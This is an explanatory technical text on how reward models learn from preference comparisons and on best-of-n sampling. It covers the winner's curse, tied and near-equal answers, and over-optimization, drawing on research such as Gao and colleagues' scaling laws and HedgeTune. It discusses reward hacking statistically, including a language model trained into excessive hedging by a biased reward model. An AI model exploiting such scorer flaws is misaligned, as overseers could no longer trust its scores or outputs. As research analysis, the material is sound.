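A reward model is usually a language model that developers have retrained to output a number instead of text. Here, an answer's true value is the score a perfect judge would give it. Khalaf and colleagues note that best-of-n sampling is subject to the winner's curse.

### Learning a score from comparisons

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same question, with a label showing which answer is better. As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, explain, the labels can come from people, from other language models or from automatic checks. The standard way to turn these labels into scores is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

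e^(r_A)/(e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Training adjusts the scores to make the actual labels as likely as possible. The penalty for each pair is log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which is small when the preferred answer has a much higher score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on score differences. A score has no meaning by itself, because adding 10 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged.

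| Score difference | Probability that a labeller prefers the better answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

For near-equal answers, a label is therefore almost a coin flip. With 400 independent labels on one pair whose true difference is 0.2, the estimated difference would have a standard error of 0.10, half the true difference. If the true difference were 2, the standard error would be 0.15, less than a tenth of it. The error can easily obscure the smaller difference, even though it is no larger in absolute terms.

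Real datasets have far fewer than 400 labels per pair. A reward model compensates by learning patterns across many related pairs, but it still has little evidence about small differences.

Labellers often have to choose even when they see no difference. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that if people would call some pairs ties, leaving out that option significantly distorts the preference strengths the reward model learns. Labels also don't record whether a preference was slight or strong. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset with four labels per pair and treated agreement among labellers as a sign of a strong preference. This raised accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over plain Bradley-Terry training, and matched the plain method's final accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs.

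Labels on tied pairs aren't always random. If labellers favour bulleted lists by the equivalent of 0.5 points, they will choose the list 62% of the time when the content is equally good. The reward model can then learn to favour lists.

### How much of the gain is real?

Suppose the true values of a language model's answers to one question follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and each score equals the true value plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. Earlier sections treated the true values as fixed, but here they vary because the answers are random draws. The answers are about equally good when s is small compared with σ.

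The variances of the true values and the noise add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + σ²). On average, the highest of n scores exceeds the average score by

κₙ√(s² + σ²),

where κₙ is again the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

Only part of this is a gain in true value. With normal distributions, the expected true value rises in a straight line with the score. The slope of that line is the covariance of true value and score divided by the variance of the scores. The covariance is s², because the noise is unrelated to the true value. The slope is therefore

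R = s²/(s² + σ²),

which is the reliability of the scores. An answer that scores one point above average has a true value R points above average, on average. Best-of-n looks only at the scores, so the same is true of the winner. Its expected gain in true value is

Rκₙ√(s² + σ²) = κₙs²/√(s² + σ²).

The rest of the score increase is overstatement. Hu and Tang derive the same result for choosing among prompts and point out that it is the breeder's equation from genetics, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring.

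A perfect scorer would gain κₙs, so a noisy one gets a fraction √R of the possible gain. For 16 answers and σ = 1, the formulas give:

| | s = 1 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, R | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Winner's score above the average | 2.50 | 1.80 |
| Winner's true value above the average | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| The same with a perfect scorer | 1.77 | 0.35 |
| Average overstatement | 1.25 | 1.73 |
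| Maximization bias | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| Selection loss | 0.52 | 0.28 |

When the spread of true values falls from 1 to 0.2, the gain in score falls by 28%, but the gain in true value falls by 94%. Someone who sees only the winning scores could easily miss the larger drop. If all 16 answers were equally good, the winner would still score 1.77 above average.

The true gain shrinks so quickly because the answers differ less in quality and the scorer is also worse at picking out the better ones. When s is much smaller than σ, the gain is roughly κₙs²/σ, so halving s cuts the gain to about a quarter. At s = 0.1, the gain is only 0.02.

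The selection loss is smaller for the near-equal answers, even though the scorer misses 80% of the possible gain. As with two options, the loss is largest when the differences are moderate. It peaks at 0.30κₙσ (0.53σ for 16 answers) when s is about 0.79σ.

In this model, drawing more answers never lowers the expected true value, because κₙ rises with n and R doesn't depend on n. But the benefit can be tiny. With s = 0.2, going from 16 answers to 1,000 raises the true gain only from 0.07 to 0.13, while the gain in score rises from 1.80 to 3.31. In real systems, true value can fall at large n, so the model's assumptions must not hold in those cases.

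Reliability also determines how often the scorer ranks two randomly drawn answers correctly. The probability is

½ + arcsin(√R)/π,

with the angle in radians. For σ = 1, this is 75% when s = 1 and 56% when s = 0.2. The scorer is equally noisy in both cases, but the second set of answers is harder to tell apart. The formula also works in reverse. A scorer that ranks 90% of such pairs correctly gets 95% of the possible gain from best-of-n, while one that ranks 60% correctly gets 31%.

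The pairs must consist of the language model's own answers to the same question. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can be misleading when the benchmark's answers differ substantially from those the reward model will score in use. The answers in a benchmark pair may also be easier to tell apart. In one part of RewardBench 2, the wrong answers respond to a slightly altered question, and several leading reward models pick the right answer out of four more than 95% of the time.

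### Scoring the same answer again

The inspector can reduce the noise by measuring each machine again. The same is true in a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly tries options with random payoffs. But a reward model is normally a fixed function of the text. If it overrates an answer by 2 points, it will do so every time, so averaging a hundred scores of that answer won't reduce the error.

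In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat reward-model noise as random for their calculations, but note that it is really a function of the question and answer, and that another model can learn it. The randomness comes from which answers the language model happens to produce.

Similar answers also tend to receive similar errors. This can help the selector, because the errors that answers share cancel when their scores are compared. *Poolwise* (2026) points out that an error depending only on the question leaves every best-of-n choice unchanged.

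If the errors have correlation c, only the part that differs between answers affects the selection, and the reliability becomes s²/(s² + (1 − c)σ²). With s = 0.2, σ = 1 and c = 0.9, reliability rises from 0.04 to 0.29, and the true gain from 16 answers rises from 0.07 to 0.19. However, if the answers fall into two groups of near-copies, the selector has only about two options, however many answers it draws.

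An error shared by all the answers to a question can still make the winning score misleading, so a score of 5 on one question and 3 on another doesn't show that the first answer is better.

Malik and colleagues compared how reward models ranked answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. The reward models slightly favoured text from the language models they were built on, or from close relatives of those models. Much of this error may cancel when all n answers come from one language model, but it can decide the winner when they come from several.

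A reward model's errors tied to length or style don't cancel when the answers differ in those respects. Yu, Wu and Block note in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) that reward models are known to favour certain formats and surface patterns that don't necessarily make an answer more correct. RM-Bench, used in *RightDiff* (2026), tests whether a reward model can detect subtle differences in content without being misled by a more polished style.

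Suppose 8 of 16 near-equal answers use bulleted lists and a reward model adds 1 point for a list. If the answers otherwise have s = 0.2 and σ = 1, the winner will use a list about 88% of the time. Over a thousand questions, independent errors would favour lists about as often as other formats, but the added point favours lists on every question.

Viswanathan and colleagues deliberately produced such an error. They built a dataset in which 80% of the pairs had one correct answer and one incorrect answer. In the other 20%, the two answers were equally correct or equally incorrect, and the label favoured the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe". They trained a reward model on these pairs and used its scores to train a language model by reinforcement learning.

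The language model first got better at the task, but then it hedged more and more and its performance fell. When it answered a riddle, it began by calling itself "possibly a nightclub or a bar but most likely a Casino", and later put "possibly" into nearly every statement. When only 10% of the pairs favoured hedging, performance still declined, but the hedging didn't become extreme. Best-of-n doesn't change the language model as this experiment did, but with the same reward model it would also favour hedging if some answers hedged more than others.

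### How accurate are reward models on close pairs?

The most direct evidence that reward models make more errors when answers are close in quality comes from speech. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of recordings that people had rated for quality. It divided the pairs into equal-sized groups by the difference between the two recordings' average ratings, then counted how often each model ranked a pair wrongly. In the group with the smallest differences, even the best of the models that output a single score was wrong at least 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Errors became much rarer as the difference grew.

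Under the normal model, a 40% error rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.36σ. But human ratings are noisy too, so some of the apparent errors on the closest pairs may be errors in the ratings.

For text, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports a similar pattern. The researchers trained ten reward models on the same preference data in different random orders, then averaged the ten score differences for each pair of answers. The larger this average, the more often GPT-4, a language model used as a separate judge, also chose the preferred answer. Many pairs had averages near zero. This evidence is weaker than the speech results because the gap was measured by the reward models themselves, not by an independent measure of quality.

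#### Equally correct answers

RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, includes a Ties subset of 102 prompts that each have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one without scoring red much higher than green. The official result depends on whether all the correct answers outscore all the wrong ones and whether the margin between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. The leading reward models scored between 67 and 91 out of 100.

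Viswanathan and colleagues used the same prompts to measure separately how well four popular reward models distinguish good answers from bad ones and how consistently they give equally good answers equal scores. They counted two scores as equal if they differed by no more than 10% of the spread of scores for that prompt.

| Reward model | Correct answer clearly outscores wrong one | Equally good answers get equal scores | Margin exceeds spread among correct answers |
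|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99% | 42% | 52% |
| Skywork V2 | 98% | 45% | 46% |
| GRM | 97% | 41% | 44% |
| ArmoRM | 93% | 35% | 21% |

All four reward models were good at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but more than half the time they gave noticeably different scores to answers that should have been equal. If scores were scattered evenly over the whole range, two of them would fall within 10% of each other 19% of the time, so the models did detect some of the ties. The test also treats all wrong answers to a prompt as equally bad. Some may be worse than others, so the models could be detecting true ties somewhat more often than the test shows.

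Equally correct answers can get very different scores. On a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, a score of −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Jack Sock, who did not win a title that year, got −18.8. The two women who won the doubles together, Barbora Strýcová and Hsieh Su-wei, got −1.7 and −8.2. If these were accurate Bradley-Terry scores, the odds of a labeller preferring Djokovic to Farah would be more than 60 million to one.

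Returning Djokovic instead of Farah involves no selection loss because both answers are correct, but returning Sock would replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

A reward model can also be oversensitive without making that second mistake. Viswanathan and colleagues describe a case in which quality comes in distinct steps and the noise is always smaller than half a step. Every better answer then outscores every worse one, but the order of equally good answers depends only on noise. Best-of-n always returns one of the best answers, so all the overstatement is maximization bias. This reward model would get a perfect result on a benchmark that only compares good answers with bad ones.

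#### Reward models with different training runs

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings. The models' scores for one correct answer about who created Superman varied widely. Banerjee and colleagues attribute such variation partly to limited preference data and partly to randomness in training.

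Some of this variation may be a shift shared by all the answers to a question, which doesn't affect best-of-n. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* measured the variation that does matter, which is how much the difference between two answers' scores changes from run to run. For one pair, the ten models scored the answer labelled as better an average of 9.16 points higher, with a standard deviation of 0.99. Variation of that size would almost never reverse such a large difference, but it could easily reverse a difference near zero.

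For another pair, the models scored the rejected answer higher by an average of 5.86 points, with a standard deviation of 0.75. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* treats an average in favor of the rejected answer as a sign that the label may be wrong. But ten models trained on the same data can also agree because they learned the same mistake, such as a preference for a certain style. Disagreement between training runs therefore reveals only part of the noise, and averaging several reward models doesn't remove the mistakes they share.

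The noise can also be larger for some answers than for others, but the gain formulas assume it is the same for all. Banerjee and colleagues simulated three options, the worst of which had a highly uncertain score. A policy that favoured options with high scores and ignored this uncertainty had a 39% chance of doing worse than picking among the three at random.

#### When the language model gets better

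The language model that writes the answers also affects how much the choice of reward model matters. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling on tasks including mathematics, coding and factual questions, using answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak model. Reward models that scored higher on RewardBench 2 also tended to select better answers, with a correlation of 0.87.

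In a smaller group of 17 reward models, the average result of the selected answers ranged from 20.8 to 56.4. Some of the weakest were models that Malik and colleagues had deliberately trained on reversed preferences. Such a model can select worse answers than a random pick. This can't happen under the gain formulas, because they are based on the assumption that the noise is unrelated to true value.

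The researchers also tried three stronger language models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. These models got more of their 16 answers right, so the choice among the answers showed less about the reward model. With these models, reward models that did well on one task no longer tended to do well on the others. The researchers kept the weaker generator for the experiment.

Best-of-n sampling can gain little when the answers' true values vary little. If a share p of the answers to a question is correct, and a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the standard deviation of their true values is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.50 when half the answers are correct and 0.22 when 95% are. In the second case, a random pick is correct 95% of the time, so even a perfect scorer could raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. But a reward model that assigns different scores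 to equally correct answers will still give the top answer a score well above the average.

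## Can drawing more samples make the chosen answer worse?

Drawing more answers never lowers the expected winning score, but it can lower the true value of the chosen answer. In the normal-noise model, true value keeps rising, although more slowly than the score, so the extra answers take computing time but do no harm. In other cases, true value rises to a peak and then falls, so the selector would have returned a better answer by stopping earlier. This is over-optimization, which many researchers call reward hacking, although best-of-n sampling involves no attempt to cheat the scorer.

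### What a decline requires

Drawing more answers raises the winning score, but it doesn't always improve the answer chosen. If answers with higher scores are always better on average, drawing more can only help. The true value of the chosen answer can decline only if some high-scoring answers are worse, on average, than answers with lower scores.

Drawing more samples can't make the chosen answer worse on average if the noise is independent and normal, with the same standard deviation σ for every answer. The average true value of answers that score x then rises with x at a rate of v(x)/σ², where v(x) is the variance of their true values. A variance can't be negative, so the average never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of true values.

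Drawing more samples can make the chosen answer worse if the scorer makes larger errors on poor answers than on good ones. Suppose 96% of a language model's answers are good, with a true value of 1, and 4% are poor, with a true value of 0. The scorer gives a good answer 2 or 0 with equal probability. It gives a poor answer 3 one time in four and −1 otherwise. The scores are right on average for both kinds, but their standard deviation is 1.7 for poor answers and 1 for good ones.

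Each answer drawn has a 1% chance of being a poor one that scores 3, and one such answer outscores every good one. If n answers are drawn, the highest-scoring answer is therefore good with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.03ⁿ. The first term is the probability that no poor answer scores 3, and the second is the probability that every answer is a poor one that scores −1.

| Answers drawn, n | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Chance that a poor answer wins |
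|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 4% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.90 | 0.96 | 4% |
| 16 | 2.15 | 0.85 | 15% |
| 100 | 2.63 | 0.37 | 63% |
| 500 | 2.99 | 0.01 | 99% |

Drawing two answers and picking the higher-scoring one works better than drawing one, because a good answer usually outscores a poor one. With five or more answers, picking the highest-scoring one does worse than picking at random, even though the winning score keeps rising as more are drawn.

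The winner's expected true value can also fall when the errors have the same distribution for every answer, if very large errors are common enough. Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution and the scorer is exact, except that it adds 20 points to one answer in 1,000, regardless of quality. With 100 answers, the winner's expected true value is 2.27, close to the 2.51 from a perfect scorer. With 1,000 answers, it is only 1.37, because there is a 63% chance that an answer with 20 extra points wins, and such answers are no better than the rest on average. A distribution is heavy-tailed if very large values are much more common than under a normal curve. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough and have no upper limit, the winner's expected true value eventually falls to that of a random answer as the number of answers grows.

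Errors can also favor worse answers. A scorer that rewards padding, for example, overrates answers that padding has made worse. Let q be the covariance between true value and error. If the two are jointly normal, the average true value still follows a straight line as the score rises, with slope (s² + q) divided by the variance of the scores. When q is below −s², the slope is negative, and best-of-n does worse on average than a random pick for every n of 2 or more. For best-of-n to improve at first and then get worse as n grows, the errors have to favor worse answers mainly among the highest-scoring ones.

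### The first careful measurements

Researchers had often seen such declines but had not measured them carefully, because doing so takes many human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, this model labelled the one it scored higher as better. The three researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. Because the gold model's labels always matched its scores, the proxies' errors did not come from random labels. The researchers then used a proxy to select answers and treated the gold model's scores as the true values.

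As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the returned answers depart from the language model's usual output. For best-of-n sampling they calculated it as

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 1.4 for 10 answers, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. With d = √KL, the gain in gold score closely followed

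R = d(α − βd),

where the researchers fitted α and β to the results for each proxy.

The αd term is roughly what independent normal noise would produce, because κₙ also grows approximately as √(ln n). The −βd² term is the departure from that model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The whole gain is lost at about 740 answers if the peak comes at 10, and at about 5 million if it comes at 100. Drawing a few times more answers than the best number therefore loses only a little of the gain.

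Gao and colleagues chose the formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000, and it predicted the results well. Larger proxies and more training data both produced higher gold scores, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments produced no explicit law for the amount of preference data.

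A larger language model, which gave better answers, gained less from selection than a smaller one, but its over-optimization was not noticeably worse. Both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same difference between proxy and gold scores.

Gao and colleagues also showed that independent normal noise can't explain the decline when true values are normal, but their experiment doesn't show which violated assumption caused it. The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement, so the results show how one reward model differs from another.

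### Finding the best number of answers

Khalaf and colleagues replace each score with its percentile, u, which is the share of the language model's answers that score lower. The highest of n percentiles is below u with probability uⁿ. If r(u) is the average true value of the answers at percentile u, the winner's expected true value is

∫₀¹ r(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

At a peak, the derivative of this with respect to n is zero:

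∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

Khalaf and colleagues call the value of n beyond which true value falls the hacking threshold.

Suppose r(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰. Average true value then rises with the score until about the 95th percentile and falls to zero at the top. The expected true value of the highest-scoring of n answers is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100), which is 0.49 for one answer, peaks at 0.82 for ten, and falls back to 0.49 for 100. Drawing 100 answers is therefore no better than drawing one, even though higher scores go with lower average true value only in the top 5%.

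Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates the threshold from a sample of answers that have both proxy scores and true scores. The true scores might come from a stronger judge that is too expensive to run on every answer. HedgeTune needs these scores only once, to set n. It can also tune related methods, such as soft best-of-n, which favours high-scoring answers but doesn't always return the top one.

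Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as the number of samples n grows, expected true value either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. This allows four shapes: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline. They assume only that true value is bounded and that the sampling method meets some conditions, which best-of-n does.

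As stated, the theorem is too general. Suppose answers are correct if their scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and wrong otherwise. The highest-scoring answer is then correct 40% of the time with one sample, 61% with three, 5% with 50 and 63% with 1,000, so its expected true value rises, falls and rises again. The single peak follows if r(u) rises to one peak and then falls. Without that condition, HedgeTune might choose a lower peak or a minimum, because the derivative is zero there too.

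In one test, Khalaf and colleagues scored 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They set true value equal to the proxy score except among the top answers, where they made it fall as the score rose. As n grew, the chosen answer's expected true value peaked and then fell, and HedgeTune found the peak. When the mismatch affected only the top 5%, a well-tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

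They then trained small proxies on another model's preferences, much as Gao and colleagues had done. With some proxies, true value again peaked and then fell as n grew, and an ordinary search over settings was enough to find a good n. If a proxy's scores conflicted with true value throughout, it was best to ignore them and return an ordinary answer.

### When wrong answers have noisier scores

On a problem with a definite answer, all correct answers have the same true value, and all wrong answers share a lower one, so any score differences within either group are noise. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses this case as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

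Going from one answer to two raises accuracy if a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. With very many answers, only the extreme upper ends of the two score distributions matter. Together, these conditions give four phases:

| Correct answer usually outscores a wrong one? | Highest scores with very many answers | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct answers | Rises towards 100% |
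| No | Correct answers | Falls at first, then rises towards 100% |
| Yes | Wrong answers | Rises at first, then falls towards zero |
| No | Wrong answers | Falls towards zero |

Suppose the reward model's scores are normally distributed, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w for wrong ones. If μ_c > μ_w and σ_w > σ_c, the model gives correct answers higher scores on average, but its scores for wrong answers vary more. Accuracy then rises at first and later falls as more samples are drawn.

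For large n, the highest of n normal scores lies roughly σ√(2 ln n) above the mean. Setting the highest correct and wrong scores equal gives a crossover at

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

This is a rough guide to the scale. It ignores how many answers are correct, and it marks where the wrong answers catch up, which isn't exactly where accuracy peaks.

The crossover is also very sensitive to the inputs. Yano and colleagues report average scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. For the reward model RAMO, the average gap is 1.2 and the standard deviations are about 0.7 and 1.2, which puts the crossover at about 20 answers. For a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, the gap is much larger than the difference in standard deviations, and the crossover is above a billion. Both reward models meet the condition for over-optimization, but only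 RAMO's crossover is low enough to be reached in practice.

#### Results on real problems

Yano and colleagues used 10,000 existing answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming, and six reward models scored the answers. For three sets of mathematics answers, they reported results separately for each reward model, giving 18 cases. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in scores in 16.

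Both conditions for accuracy to rise and then fall held in about 71% of individual cases. Yet overall accuracy kept increasing up to 8,192 answers for the four reward models in the table. One likely reason is that many crossovers lie beyond that number. Another is that real scores often aren't normally distributed. For two of the Skywork models, only 23% to 45% of the sets of scores passed a standard test of fit to a normal curve.

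The researchers also tested an early-stopping rule that needs no correctness labels. As answers arrive, the rule fits a mixture of two normal distributions to their scores and treats the group with the higher mean as correct. If the group with the lower mean has the larger spread, the rule calculates n* and stops sampling after drawing that many answers. It always draws at least 32, because the approximation is unreliable for fewer.

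The next table compares accuracy with 32 answers and with a budget of 8,192. The last three columns cover only the problems that Yano and colleagues classed as showing reward hacking.

| Reward model | All: 32 | All: 8,192 | All: 8,192 with stopping rule | Hacking: 32 | Hacking: 8,192 | Hacking: 8,192 with stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
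| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 37.6% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 39.4% | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

The hacking problems are a selected group, so their steep declines aren't typical. On these problems the stopping rule prevented only part of the loss. With the three reward models that had the largest losses, accuracy was still well below its level at 32 answers. The rule's clearest benefit was that it drew 21% to 32% fewer answers with almost no change in overall accuracy.

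The rule can also stop too soon if the higher-scoring group is the wrong one. Wrong answers had the higher average score in 11% of cases. Stopping early could do harm when they also had the smaller spread, which happened in only about 1.4% of cases.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso argued that heavy-tailed reward-model errors dominate at high scores. Yano and colleagues later qualified this, noting that a heavy tail in the scores as a whole doesn't necessarily make accuracy fall, because correct answers may supply most of the very high scores.

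Even when accuracy does approach 100%, it does so more slowly with a reward model than with a perfect checker. If each answer is correct with probability p, a perfect checker fails only when all n answers are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a reward model whose scores are normally distributed, the failure rate falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of n.

### A judge that prefers the wrong answer

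In the tail-competition model, wrong answers are chosen because the scores are noisy. Drawing more samples can also make the chosen answer worse when the scores have no randomness, if the judge consistently prefers something other than the truth. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses a case that can be solved mathematically. A model learns to predict a number from data, then makes k random guesses for a new question. A judge scores each guess by how close it is to the judge's own preferred number, which may differ from the correct one. The error is the squared distance between the chosen guess and the correct number.

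A simplified version with one question shows why there can be a best number of guesses. Suppose the correct number is 1, the guesses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge picks the guess closest to 3. A single guess has an average squared error of 2. Drawing more guesses pulls the chosen one upwards, at first towards the correct number, and with five guesses the error falls to 0.47. With more, the chosen guess overshoots, and by 100 guesses the error is above 2 again. As the number of guesses grows without limit, the chosen guess approaches 3 and the error approaches 4.

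In the full model, the error keeps falling as k grows if the judge's preferred number is close enough to the correct one. If the two numbers are equal, the error falls in proportion to 1/k² when k is large. If they are far enough apart, the error is lowest at a finite k.

Halder and Pehlevan's selector chooses guesses at random, with a temperature that controls how strongly it favours high scores. At zero temperature it becomes best-of-k. Lowering the temperature narrows the range of judges for which more guesses always help. For a fixed k, the best temperature can also be above zero, because a less selective rule gives less weight to the judge's mistakes.

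They checked these predictions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct answering GSM8K problems and Mistral-7B-Instruct judging the answers, and again found a best number of samples and a best temperature. The result agrees with the theory but doesn't show that the same mechanism caused it, because language-model answers aren't normally distributed numbers.

### Is best-of-n optimal when n is well chosen?

If sampling too many answers can do harm, the obvious remedy is to choose the number of samples, n, carefully. Researchers disagree about whether this makes best-of-n as good as any other method.

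Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, judge a method by the expected true value of the answer it returns. They assume that the reward model has a small average squared error, ε², on answers from the original language model. This assumption allows large errors if they are rare. On a scale from 0 to 1, a reward model that scores one in 100 answers as 1 when it is worth 0, and scores the rest exactly, has ε² = 0.01. A sample of 100 answers then has a 63% chance of including at least one that is wrongly scored.

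The results also depend on coverage, or how often the language model produces good answers. Let π(y) be the probability that the language model gives answer y, and π*(y) the probability under a better policy used for comparison. The coverage coefficient, C, is the average of π*(y)/π(y) over the better policy's answers. If the better policy draws only from the best 1% of the model's answers, in their original proportions, then C = 100.

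Huang and colleagues prove that for C of at least 16, no selection method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than

¼√(Cε²).

With C = 100 and ε² = 0.01, this loss is 0.25, a quarter of the whole scale. This is a worst-case result, meaning that for any method, some set of true values and errors produces at least this much loss.

If π*(y)/π(y) is limited for every answer y, best-of-n can match the best possible guarantee with the right n. If only the average ratio is limited, best-of-n can fall short. In either case, drawing too many answers can make it perform worse. InferenceTimePessimism, a more cautious selection method, has been proven to achieve the best possible guarantee when only the average ratio is limited, and to do so without getting worse as the number of answers grows.

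Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion under different assumptions. Block is an author of both papers. They measure the reward model's accuracy by pairwise error, which is how often the reward model and true value rank two typical answers differently, rather than by squared error. They judge the chosen answer by its win rate rather than its expected true value. The win rate is the chance that the chosen answer is better than a random answer from the language model, with a tie counting as half a win. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal.

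| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model error | Average squared difference from true value | Disagreement about which of two answers is better |
| Measure of success | Expected true value | Win rate |
| Best-of-n with a well-chosen n | Optimal under strict coverage, but not in general | Optimal |
| Best-of-n with n too large | Can get worse | Can get worse |

Sriraman and Block argue that their measures suit the way people train and use reward models. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the answer that best-of-n selects. Reward models also usually learn from comparisons, so there may be no numerical true value to predict. Sriraman and Block describe the weakness that Huang and colleagues found as an artifact of the earlier assumptions, but acknowledge that the results don't formally contradict each other.

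The two measures of success can rank choices very differently. Suppose the best answer in 1,000 is worth 100 and all the others are worth between 0 and 1. Returning an answer from the 99th percentile instead of the best one lowers the win rate by only about 1 percentage point but loses at least 99 in true value. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss in expected true value.

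Near-equal answers create the reverse problem, because choosing the worse of two answers that differ by 0.001 loses almost no true value but turns a win into a loss in a direct comparison. Exact ties also inflate the pairwise error. If 95% of answers are correct and the reward model never gives two answers the same score, its pairwise error is at least 0.45, even if it always scores correct answers above wrong ones. With that ranking, best-of-n has no selection loss whenever at least one answer is correct.

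There is less disagreement about tasks where every answer is either right or wrong. Expected true value and win rate then differ only by scale and a constant, and Sriraman and Block note that the earlier analysis also found best-of-n optimal in this case if n is well chosen. The disagreement is mainly about tasks such as conversation and creative writing, where quality varies by degree. For those tasks, the choice of theory depends on whether it matters how much better an answer is, or only that it is better.

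The experiments don't clearly favour either method. Huang and colleagues found several cases where InferenceTimePessimism reached a higher true value than best-of-n. Sriraman and Block interpreted the same experiments as showing that well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better or needed fewer samples. But tuning n requires some information about true value. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, the reward model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising while accuracy fell, so those scores alone could not have been used to decide when to stop sampling.

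## How can a selector avoid rewarding noise?

Even with a well-chosen n, the winning score is too high and the winner may be the wrong option. Shrinkage and second scorers mainly correct the reported score. A selector can improve the choice itself by averaging several scorers, penalizing suspicious answers and measuring the leading candidates again.

### Shrinking the winning score

Shrinkage pulls a score towards the average, and pulls harder when the scores are less reliable. Suppose the options' true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and each score adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. For an option that scores x, the relative likelihood of a true value μ is

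exp(−(μ − m)²/(2s²) − (x − μ)²/(2σ²)).

The first term makes true values far from the average unlikely, and the second makes large errors unlikely. The likelihood is highest where (μ − m)/s² = (x − μ)/σ², which gives

μ = m + R(x − m),

where R = s²/(s² + σ²) is the reliability of the scores. The exponent is quadratic in μ, so the distribution is normal and its highest point is also its average. Statisticians call this average the posterior mean.

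Suppose a factory's machines make 10 parts an hour on average, with s = 1, and the inspector's gauge has normal noise with σ = 1. Then R = 0.5, and a machine measured at 13 has an expected output of 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 11.5 parts an hour.

The inspector needs no further correction for having picked the highest reading. The readings alone determine which machine the inspector picks, so the choice adds no information about that machine's output beyond what the readings provide. The forecast is 11.5 whether 13 was the highest of two readings or of two thousand. Its accuracy does depend on the values of m, s and σ used to calculate it.

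When all the options have the same noise, shrinkage pulls every score towards the average by the same proportion. This keeps the options in the same order, so it doesn't change the selection loss. If the noise is normal, no rule based on the scores does better on average than picking the highest, because a higher score never means a lower expected true value.

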